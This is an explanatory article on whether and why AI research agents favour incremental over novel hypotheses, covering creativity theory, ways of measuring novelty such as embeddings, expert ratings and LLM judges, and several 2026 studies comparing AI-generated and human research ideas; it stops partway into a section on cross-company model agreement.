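# Why AI systems favour incremental hypotheses in open-ended research, and what tests of novelty have shown

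## What makes a scientific hypothesis incremental or novel?

A language model is a computer system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools such as a literature search, a programming environment or laboratory instruments, and run over many steps. Agents already do a good deal of scientific work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents took only weeks to produce notes, draft papers and machine-written proofs on five subjects from optimization and the physical sciences, faster than the human authors could check them.

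Many of AI's best-known successes have come on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the outcome, such as a proof or a benchmark score. In open-ended research, the researcher has to choose the hypotheses and decide what would count as an answer. Several groups have reported that AI systems favour incremental hypotheses in this kind of research, meaning ones that change one element of published work and keep its question and assumptions. This complaint covers at least four different claims.

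The boldest criticism is that language models cannot produce a novel hypothesis at all. The usual argument, as Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, is that a model learns a probability distribution over existing text, so it can reach only simple derivations of rules it has already seen. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, builds a similar view into an economic model of research. On this view, if doctors know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, an AI tool can predict the effect at 30 but not reliably at 100. Gans takes this assumption from earlier critics and does not test it. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the British funding agency ARIA, doubt the criticism, and they built simulated worlds with invented laws to test what models can discover.

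A weaker claim is that models can produce novel hypotheses but rarely do. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas from small sets of papers and found that the ideas stayed close to those papers, although every set of instructions asked for novelty. This finding describes how often the models departed from the papers under particular conditions, and does not establish a limit on what they could propose.

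Other research suggests that agents have ambitious ideas but do not pursue them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours of a six-day run. How the agents are set up may be partly responsible. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used scheduled self-assessments and a supervising agent that kept the others to their chosen direction. Without both, the agents rediscovered 57.9% of a paper's withheld findings on one task, down from 75.8%.

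The remaining claim is that AI systems trust published claims over evidence. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) argues in general terms that discovery systems treat established principles as fixed, which keeps them from challenging foundational assumptions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents at work and found that in 68% of them the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. This is a related fault, but an agent that ignores its own measurements need not be trusting the literature instead. Only an experiment in which the measurements and the literature disagree can show whether it is.

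A single novel hypothesis from a model would refute the claim that models cannot produce one, but models might still do so only rarely. It also wouldn't show what agents do with a bold idea once they have one.

### How a model arrives at a hypothesis

In pre-training, developers train a model on a very large body of text, much of it scientific, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model can then assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. To get a hypothesis, a user writes a prompt, usually an instruction with some background. Tang and Yang's simplest prompt contains five seed papers as the starting point for the idea and a request to "propose one novel research idea grounded in the literature". The model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore yield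 a different hypothesis on the next run, though likely continuations turn up more often than unlikely ones.

A sentence can be new as a whole even if each word in it was likely to follow the words before it. The fact that language models generate text by predicting likely next words is therefore not enough to show whether they can be original or can only repeat the familiar.

Preference tuning shifts a model's probabilities towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer, and may be one source of caution. Reasoning models are further trained to write out long working before they answer, which lets them draft several hypotheses and discard some.

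The choice of background papers also affects how novel a hypothesis is. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented case where the goal is to make language models reason more reliably on unfamiliar problems. A search for similar papers returns three known techniques for improving reasoning, and the resulting hypothesis combines them. A search that follows links between concepts across subfields leads instead to methods for learning causes, and the hypothesis builds on those.

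Most systems then add a round of selection. In the frameworks that Tang and Yang compared, a model may criticise and revise its own idea, have separate models score it, discuss it with other models in assigned roles, or enter it in a tournament against rival hypotheses. Each of these methods can discard unusual ideas as easily as bad ones.

Testing the hypothesis requires a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, roles and a working loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, carries out the tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the record and starts again. ARIA's system, Albert, uses a simple form of this loop. An Explorer makes baseline observations. A Theorist reads the record and writes several hypotheses with different levels of risk, each with an experiment. A Director either picks one for a Technician to test or decides that the theory is complete. When the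 record grows too long, a Chronicler condenses it.

Rowstron and Chadha separated the roles so that they could trace a failure to its source, and the same separation helps show which role makes the system cautious. The Theorist may never write down a risky hypothesis, or it may write one in every round while the Director always picks the safe alternative. In the second case, a test that collected only the Theorist's ideas would rate the system as adventurous.

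### Kinds of novelty

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew two distinctions that researchers still use. The first, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), is between an idea that is new to the person who has it and an idea that nobody has had before. This difference is hard to establish for language models, because an idea may have appeared in their training data. Partly for this reason, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, left a whole preprint server out of their survey, because its papers are standard training material and a model could have reproduced their hypotheses from memory. Tests of rediscovery, such as Du and Chung's, measure only novelty for the proposer, by checking whether agents can reach a finding that people already have but the agents have not seen.

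Boden's second distinction is between three ways of producing an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, without changing its rules. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms could not have arrived at the structure of benzene, whose carbon atoms form a ring. August Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string be open, and a new field of chemistry followed. Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before.

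Stomach ulcers make a convenient example. In the late 1970s most physicians regarded them as a disease of excess acid. Consider three hypotheses from that position:

1. A drug that suppresses acid all day heals more ulcers than one that works for a few hours.
2. Ulcers return because the stomach's protective mucus has weakened, and a drug that restores it will prevent relapse.
3. A bacterium living in the stomach causes most ulcers, and antibiotics can cure them.

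The hypothesis about longer-acting drugs is incremental because it changes only the duration of a known treatment. The mucus hypothesis concerns a less studied part of the same theory, in which ulcers result from an imbalance between acid and the stomach's defences. The bacterial hypothesis, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall put forward in the early 1980s, discarded the assumption that bacteria could not live somewhere so acidic. It also changed the question from how to control acid to how to clear an infection.

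Warren and Marshall's hypothesis that a bacterium causes most ulcers needed no exotic technique, since microscopes and antibiotics were already available. A hypothesis can combine known methods in a new way, use a new method, or address a new question, and it can be very new in one of these respects but ordinary in the others. A novel hypothesis can also be false. The idea that a fungus causes most ulcers would have been wrong, though about as novel as Warren and Marshall's.

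In 2009 Boden thought combination would be the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers. Programs could easily produce new combinations, but none had enough knowledge to pick out the interesting ones. Language models have removed much of that obstacle. Shahhosseini and colleagues now place most methods of generating ideas with language models at the combinational or exploratory level, with transformation "still elusive". They present these placements as tendencies, based more on how the methods work than on measurement.

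### How novel is human research?

Most human research is also incremental. Boden observes that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring conceptual spaces that their rare transformative ideas had opened.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) measured how often papers in biomedical chemistry build on known pairings of chemicals and how often they introduce new ones. The study built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same abstract. Each link in a new paper either repeated a known pairing, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or introduced a chemical that was not yet in the network. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new pairings of known chemicals and 1.8% involved a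 new chemical. These proportions barely changed over the period, even though the ratio of untried to known pairings rose from 22 to 188.

These figures probably understate how often scientists take risks, because failed projects produce no abstracts. The measure is also coarse, since a paper that overturns the accepted account of how two chemicals interact would still count as a repeat.

Highly cited papers also tend to be mostly conventional, but with some unusual combinations of sources. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) studied 17.9 million papers from all fields. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. They used a paper's median pair to measure how conventional its foundations were, and the pair at the tenth percentile to measure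 whether it contained anything unusual. They then counted "hits", papers among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Hits per 100 papers | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional foundations | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional foundations | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The papers cited most added a few unusual combinations to otherwise very familiar material. Citations measure how a paper is received, so part of the effect may be that readers take up a strange idea more easily when the rest of the paper looks familiar. Like the ideas in influential papers, an AI system's ideas can rest mostly on established work, and what matters is whether they also include an unusual element.

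Published papers cannot show which ideas scientists considered and passed over. The survey by Bao and colleagues comes closer by asking scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on puzzles from their own papers and to report how willing they would be to pursue each one. Willingness rose most with the hypothesis's perceived probability of being true (coefficient 0.31), and much less with its feasibility (0.13) or novelty (0.12). These are stated intentions, but they agree with the publication record.

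### When an incremental choice is rational

Foster and colleagues asked whether risky projects earn enough extra citations to justify the risk. For a scientist who wants only citations, the expected return on a project is its chance of success multiplied by the citations that a successful project of its kind receives. Papers that only repeated known pairings averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new pairing 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A new pairing therefore matches the expected return of a repeat project if its chance of success is 8.38/11.00, or 0.76, of the repeat project's chance. For a new chemical, the figure is 0.65. If repeat projects succeed 80% of the time, the riskier ones must succeed about 61% and 52% of the time to match them. The researchers think success rates that high are unlikely, which makes repetition the sensible strategy for anyone who needs a steady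 record. Winners of major prizes take more risks than their peers, which the researchers explain by arguing that the hope of exceptional recognition leads some scientists to take an occasional risk.

A research strategy that is sensible for an individual scientist can slow progress in the field as a whole. A companion study, described in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), found that research grows more conservative as a field ages, whereas in simulations the most efficient strategies grew riskier.

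An agent has no career to protect, but it still faces the cost of tests. The model Gans uses, by the economists Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, shows why that cost rises with novelty. In the model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, the uncertainty about a question at distance *d* from the nearer one is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. The cost of a search with a given chance of success is proportional to this uncertainty. In a gap of length 10, the uncertainty is 0.9 one step from a known answer and 2.5 in the middle, so the same chance of success costs nearly three times as much in the middle. A discovery there may be worth more, so the best choice depends on whether the extra value covers the extra cost.

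ARIA's alloy test gave agents much the same trade-off. They had to find a good mixture of 40 compounds, and every experiment after the fifteenth lowered their score. When the agents could write their own code, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran about 35 experiments on average and tended to make small changes to its best candidate. Google's Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 and searched far more widely. Gemini found better materials on average, but its larger searches hit time and computing limits much more often. Rowstron and Chadha judged the cautious approach less spectacular but better suited to the budget.

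The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned their most ambitious targets in the first few hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for that decision.

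## How is the novelty of an idea measured?

Proving that an idea is new would require comparing it with everything ever published, which nobody can do. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as expert opinion, the distance between texts, a search for earlier versions of the idea, or a comparison with what scientists did next. These measures can give different results for the same idea, so any finding about AI and novelty depends partly on which measure was used.

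### Asking experts

In a blind expert rating, specialists score ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. This keeps prejudice about AI out of the scores, as long as the writing style doesn't reveal the author. But the method is slow. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas blind. Even good experts know only part of the literature, and *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts often struggle to explain why one idea is more novel than another.

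Experts also disagree with each other. In a study of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper out of a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A handful of raters therefore cannot settle whether AI ideas are slightly more or slightly less novel than human ones.

Bao and colleagues surveyed the source papers' own authors, who know the puzzle better than any outsider. These authors were all given the same notice that AI had written the hypotheses, so their answers can still be used to compare one model with another, but not to separate an author's view of a hypothesis from a reaction to its origin. Authors may also find a hypothesis familiar because they have considered it privately, even if nobody has published it.

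A shadow evaluation extends author rating to a whole project. An agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. However, they know that an agent did the work, and they may prefer the approach they chose themselves. Grading also takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Their review form had a separate score for originality, and one agent's paper was clearly rejected despite scoring 3 out of 4 on it.

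Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a main conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

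A paper's acceptance is weak evidence of novelty because reviewers also weigh soundness, clarity and importance, and much of the outcome depends on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

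### Measuring the distance between texts

Embeddings make it possible to compare thousands of ideas without any experts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. It can be pictured as an arrow, and the angle θ between two arrows reflects how different the texts are. Cosine distance turns that angle into a number:

$$d(x,y) = 1-\cos\theta = 1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

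The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite arrows.

Tang and Yang use it to define two measures. Exploration breadth is the average distance between the ideas in a set. For *n* ideas it is

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Exploration distance is the distance between one idea and the centre of its seed papers. To find the centre *c*, Tang and Yang add the embeddings of the five seed papers, each scaled to length 1, and scale the sum to length 1 as well:

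$$\text{distance}(x) = d(x,c), \qquad c = \frac{\sum_p e_p}{\left\|\sum_p e_p\right\|}$$

A set of ideas can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, if a model proposes the same remote idea ten times, the set's exploration distance is large but its breadth is close to zero.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the centre of the seed papers points to 0°, and three AI ideas and three human ideas lie at the angles below.

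| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 10°, 20°, −15° | 40°, −50°, 70° |
| Distances from the seed centre | 0.015, 0.060, 0.034 | 0.234, 0.357, 0.658 |
| Mean exploration distance | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Distances between pairs | 0.015, 0.094, 0.181 | 1.000, 0.134, 1.500 |
| Exploration breadth | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The human ideas lie further from the seed papers and further from each other. Gaps in real data are much smaller.

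Suppose the model also answers with a recipe for onion soup, whose embedding lies at 90°. The recipe has an exploration distance of 1, higher than any human idea in the table. Adding it to the three AI ideas raises their breadth from 0.10 to 0.51. By these measures, a system looks more exploratory if it sometimes gives off-topic answers.

Embedding similarity can also make a new idea look unoriginal. "Bacteria can live in the stomach" and "bacteria cannot live in the stomach" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may place them close together, even though the first claim overturned a theory of ulcers. Bao and colleagues concede that embedding similarity doesn't separate the objects of a hypothesis from the relations and mechanisms it proposes.

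They also tested such measures against scientists' judgements, using 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, with both hypotheses in each pair rated by the same scientist. Embedding distance identified the hypothesis that the scientist found more novel about as often as chance would, and measures based on unfamiliar word sequences did no better. This may be partly because an unusual text is not the same as a novel concept. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose a refinement that compares the density of ideas around a given idea with the density around its neighbours, which should help when some fields publish far more than others.

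Distances work better for comparing large collections of ideas than for scoring single ideas. Even then, someone has to read a sample to check that the distant ideas are relevant.

### Searching the literature and predicting it

A more direct test is to look for earlier publications of the same idea. The Idea Novelty Checker, built by Shahid and colleagues, gathers a broad set of papers through keyword and text searches and narrows it with embeddings. A language model then ranks the remaining papers and classifies the idea as new or not. Finding the same idea in an older paper shows that it isn't new, but finding no match is much less conclusive, since the earlier version may use different terms or be missing from the database.

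Other tests use later human papers as the answer key. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. A language model scored how closely each answer matched the real insight. On 60 answers, its scores tracked those of two PhD students fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,386 papers from 2024 and asked models to pick out the earlier papers that had inspired each one. When OpenAI's GPT-4o narrowed 75 candidates to three, it kept 45.7% of the true inspirations, compared with the 4% expected from random picks. *PreScience*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, describes a benchmark of the whole research process, based on roughly 100,000 papers.

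These tests have a definite answer, but they reward models for predicting what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly. They can also rank ideas in the opposite order from exploration distance. If the next human paper was a small step, a model that predicted it exactly would score very well in *GIANTS* but poorly on distance. *GIANTS* also supplies the right two papers, and *ResearchBench* includes the right ones among its candidates, so neither tests whether a model would have considered those papers unprompted.

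Hidden-rule worlds, like those that Rowstron and Chadha built at ARIA, test discovery without relying on the literature. Researchers invent a world's laws for the test, so they know exactly what the agent should find, and the agent cannot recall the answer from its training data. Success is good evidence that an agent can discover something it has never read. But the researchers chose the problem and made sure that it had an answer, so we learn little from the test about whether an agent would choose an original question in a real field.

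### Can language models judge novelty?

Many systems that generate ideas rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores ideas in place of a human expert. These judges often select the ideas too, so a poor judge can distort both the ideas and their evaluation.

To test how well a judge rates novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty they already know. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, Lin, Peng and Fang assumed that the later of two papers is more novel. This is wrong when a routine paper follows a breakthrough. Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares what authors claim is new with what peer reviewers wrote about it.

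*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, published in October 2026 by a team from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, also uses peer reviews. Its material comes from ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 extract every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student who checked 50 of these passages agreed with the model on 47. The researchers then built three pools of ideas:

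- 154 novel human ideas, from accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area. Most reviewers had praised their originality and none had disputed it.
- 145 less novel human ideas, from rejected papers rated in the bottom tenth. Most reviewers had disputed their originality and none had praised it.
- 154 AI ideas, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single pass when it received only a research area and a request for a novel idea.

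The researchers assumed that every AI idea was less novel than the human ideas in the top pool. To check this assumption, the professor compared 30 pairs, each with one human idea and one AI idea, without knowing which was which. In 25 of the pairs, the strongest judge had failed to pick the human idea. The professor picked the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the AI ideas novel.

Six models acted as judges. In the main test, each model saw two ideas from the same area and had to pick the more novel one. It judged each pair six times, three times in each order, and its majority choice counted as its answer. The table shows how often each judge was right, with ties counted as failures.

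| Judge | Correct, two human ideas | Correct, human idea against AI idea | Ties, human idea against AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 5.2% |

These pairs should have been easy, since the human ideas came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. Most ideas lie in between, where judges would probably do worse. Five of the six judges also did worse when AI ideas were involved, so a judge that does well on human papers may be unreliable on the ideas it is meant to score.

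Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In one prompt, the researchers told the judge, GPT-5.4, that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel, and asked which. It was right on 93.5% of the pairs that included an AI idea. When they removed the mention of reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, its accuracy fell to 40.9%. The two prompts led to different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs. The mention of reviewers may have helped for the wrong reason, by hinting that one of the ideas came from a real submission. The swings remained when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in a common format to test whether writing style explained them.

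The labels in this study may contain mistakes, because nobody checked every AI idea. Mistakes would affect the accuracy figures but not the finding that verdicts are unstable, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

The usual remedies helped little. More reasoning improved results by at most 7 points and sometimes made them worse. Giving the judge five abstracts of related work helped some models but not others. The researchers read ten cases in which these abstracts had turned a correct verdict by GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. Sometimes the model dismissed a novel idea because one of the papers resembled it, or because it could match each component to a different paper. It also called an AI-written proposal about taste and smell novel after finding that none of the five papers covered all of it, although it had earlier recognised the proposal as "a broad composition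 of known components".

A more thorough search did not solve the problem. A judge based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 11 points lower. Two tools built to check novelty, including the one by Shahid and colleagues, did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

The choice of prompt for the judge matters most when developers claim that their system produces more novel ideas than another. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 itself as the judge, Opus won 38.3% of the pairs under one prompt and 66.9% under another, so a developer could reach either conclusion from the same ideas.

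Bao and colleagues gave LLM judges the same nine-point scale as the scientists, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that LLM judges similarly preferred AI-written research questions, whereas human experts preferred the questions from real papers. This bias is not universal. All six judges in the table chose the human idea more often than the AI idea, although those human ideas were among the conference's best.

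*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that models gave reasons much like those of human experts but often reached different verdicts on novelty, so a convincing explanation does not make a verdict reliable.

Training a model on expert ratings looks more promising. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on their scientists' preferences, and it picked the hypothesis the scientist found more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social-science pairs. Both figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, though the reviewers judged full papers rather than single hypotheses. Such a model also learns current preferences, so it could underrate ideas that depart from them.

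### What else can distort a comparison?

Leakage occurs when a model has been trained on the papers it is supposed to anticipate. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only papers from 2024, but a date limit works only for models trained before the papers appeared. *GIANTS* tests models on papers published after July 2023, which keeps those papers out of its own training set, but the newer commercial models in the comparison may have been trained on many of them. Answers can also leak through the prompt, so Bao and colleagues discarded any background text that too closely resembled the source paper's hypothesis.

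Leakage can bias a test against a study's conclusion. Tang and Yang tested how well AI ideas matched the next year's research topics. Any leaked papers should have helped the AI systems, but their ideas still matched those topics less well than human papers did.

Differences in writing style can reveal whether a person or an AI produced an idea, or affect the idea's embedding. For example, human abstracts usually report results, which a model that has run no experiments would have to invent. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore removed results from the human abstracts. Tang and Yang used a language model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, to extract the research question and methods from every text, and compared only those. Extraction makes the texts more alike, but it may also remove the detail that made an idea unusual. Gemma had also generated some of the AI ideas, so it was partly summarising its own output.

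The choice of human comparison group can matter as much as the measure. A published paper takes months of work and has usually survived several rounds of selection, while an AI idea may come from a single run. Tang and Yang compared AI ideas with later papers that cited at least one of the five seed papers. A human author might cite one of them for a minor point in a different project, whereas the AI systems received all five and, in the simplest set-up, were asked to ground their idea in them. This difference probably explains some of the human papers' extra distance. A fairer comparison would give scientists the same five abstracts and the same instructions.

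### A checklist for claims about AI novelty

1. Does the claim concern what a model can propose, what it usually proposes, or what it pursues?
2. Who or what judged novelty, and did the judge know which ideas came from AI?
3. If the judge was a language model, did the researchers check it against experts on AI-written ideas, and did the result hold under other prompts?
4. If the measure was a distance, did anyone check that the distant ideas were relevant?
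5. Could the model have read the answer during training, or found it in the prompt or online?
6. Did the human ideas come from people with the same material, time and instructions?
7. How many ideas or papers did the researchers generate, submit and discard for each success they report?
8. Which models did they test, and are stronger ones now available?

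## Do AI-generated ideas stay closer to existing research than human ones?

Three large studies from 2026 compared AI ideas with published papers, and in all three the AI ideas were less varied. The evidence that AI ideas also stay closer to earlier work is weaker. One study found that they do, a second found little sign of it, and the third found that one model's proposals repeated earlier papers less often than new human papers did.

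### Ideas from the same five papers

Tang and Yang made the largest comparison. They grouped papers into research areas by their references, since papers that cite the same earlier work usually study related problems. This produced 155 areas in 12 fields, including pancreatic cancer and offshore wind power. From these areas they drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers and gave AI systems the papers' titles and abstracts.

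Five frameworks generated ideas from each set. The simplest prompts a model for an idea in one step. AI Scientist adds self-criticism, ResearchAgent adds scoring, Agent Laboratory adds a discussion between assigned roles, and Co-Scientist adds a tournament. These four could also search for more papers, but only those already available when the seed papers came out. Every framework included instructions to produce novel ideas, and Agent Laboratory's specified an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

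Four of the five models were fairly small open models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was too expensive to use throughout, so it accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with seed papers from 2022. Tang and Yang discarded the failed runs, which left 219,655 ideas.

The breadth measure compares the AI ideas with the seed papers in the same area. The other measures compare them with later papers that cited at least one seed paper. Frontier coverage is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year that also appear in a group of ideas. The citation score of an AI idea is the average for the 20 human papers closest to it, adjusted for research area and year.

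| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Human papers for the GPT-5.4 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than the human papers overall, and less varied in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were slightly more varied, but the difference could be due to chance. In every field, the AI ideas were closer to the seed papers than the human papers were.

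GPT-5.4's ideas were less varied and closer to the seed papers than those of any other model, while the ideas from Llama 3.1, the smallest of the five, were the furthest from them. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose ideas matched the human papers on the citation score. Its frontier coverage was very low, but coverage grows with the number of ideas in the group, and the human figure for the same small sample was also low.

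Tang and Yang also had a language model check what was new in each idea. Only 10.5% of the ideas addressed a question absent from the seed papers, whereas 90.4% used a method absent from them. In one example, the seed papers were about neural networks for graphs and included one on random walks and another on a technique called polynomial attention. The simplest framework proposed using polynomial attention to process random walks. ResearchAgent combined the two with a couple of further techniques, and Co-Scientist combined random walks with a polynomial method of its own. All of these count as new methods, but they address a question already posed in the seed papers. Tang and Yang give no equivalent figures for human papers, so it is unclear how much more often people ask new questions.

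### Kinds of contribution

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) asked whether models propose the same kinds of research as people. They collected 11,683 papers, about half from three machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted each paper's main idea and identified the earlier papers that had most directly led to it, about six on average. The researchers then gave nine other models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each model proposed one new idea.

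Every idea got two labels. The first gave one of seven reasons for the study: a contradiction, a missing explanation, an assumption that is too narrow, missing evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, or a "bridge" between lines of work that nobody has connected. For instance, a study of why ulcers return after treatment would start from a missing explanation, and a proposal to combine research on stomach acid with research on mucus would start from a bridge. The second label described the contribution: synthesising existing approaches, extending one to new conditions, making one more robust, deriving a formal result, measuring something systematically, building a tool or system, or optimising a solution.

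GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked 150 cases and largely agreed with it. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.84 for the reason and 0.81 for the contribution.

Bridges motivated 12.1% of the human ideas but 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas.

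Chen and colleagues summarised the spread of labels with normalised entropy. If *p* is the share of ideas that carry a given label, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c=1}^{7} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The result is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. A source that gave 60% of its ideas one label and divided the rest evenly among the other six would score 0.71.

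| Source | Entropy, reason for the study | Entropy, contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.642 | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 | 0.735 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human mix, but about 35% of their ideas would still need a different reason to match the human proportions. The labelling model rated Claude's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, yet they leaned heavily towards bridges.

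The wording of the ideas follows the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a single sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of ideas from the two models they examined and 2.35% of human ideas. "Replace" was more common among the human ideas, at 9.13% compared with 0.92% for the models.

Two models that received summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved further from the human mix. Two models that Chen and colleagues allowed to reason at length before answering also moved further from it. The share of bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

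The task probably produces some of these bridges. The prompt describes the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and includes an instruction to find gaps across a set of papers. Chen and colleagues report that other wordings made little difference, but any prompt that presents six related papers encourages the model to combine them. The human ideas were extracted using a prompt about how each paper departed from earlier work, which may have hidden the fact that some papers began as combinations. These effects could plausibly explain part of the gap between 12% and 47%, but probably not all of it.

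### Do models from different companies agree?

If each model tends to produce different hypotheses, a scientist could get a wide range by asking several. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested this with 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 materials-science papers from a 2025 workshop and 52 papers from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

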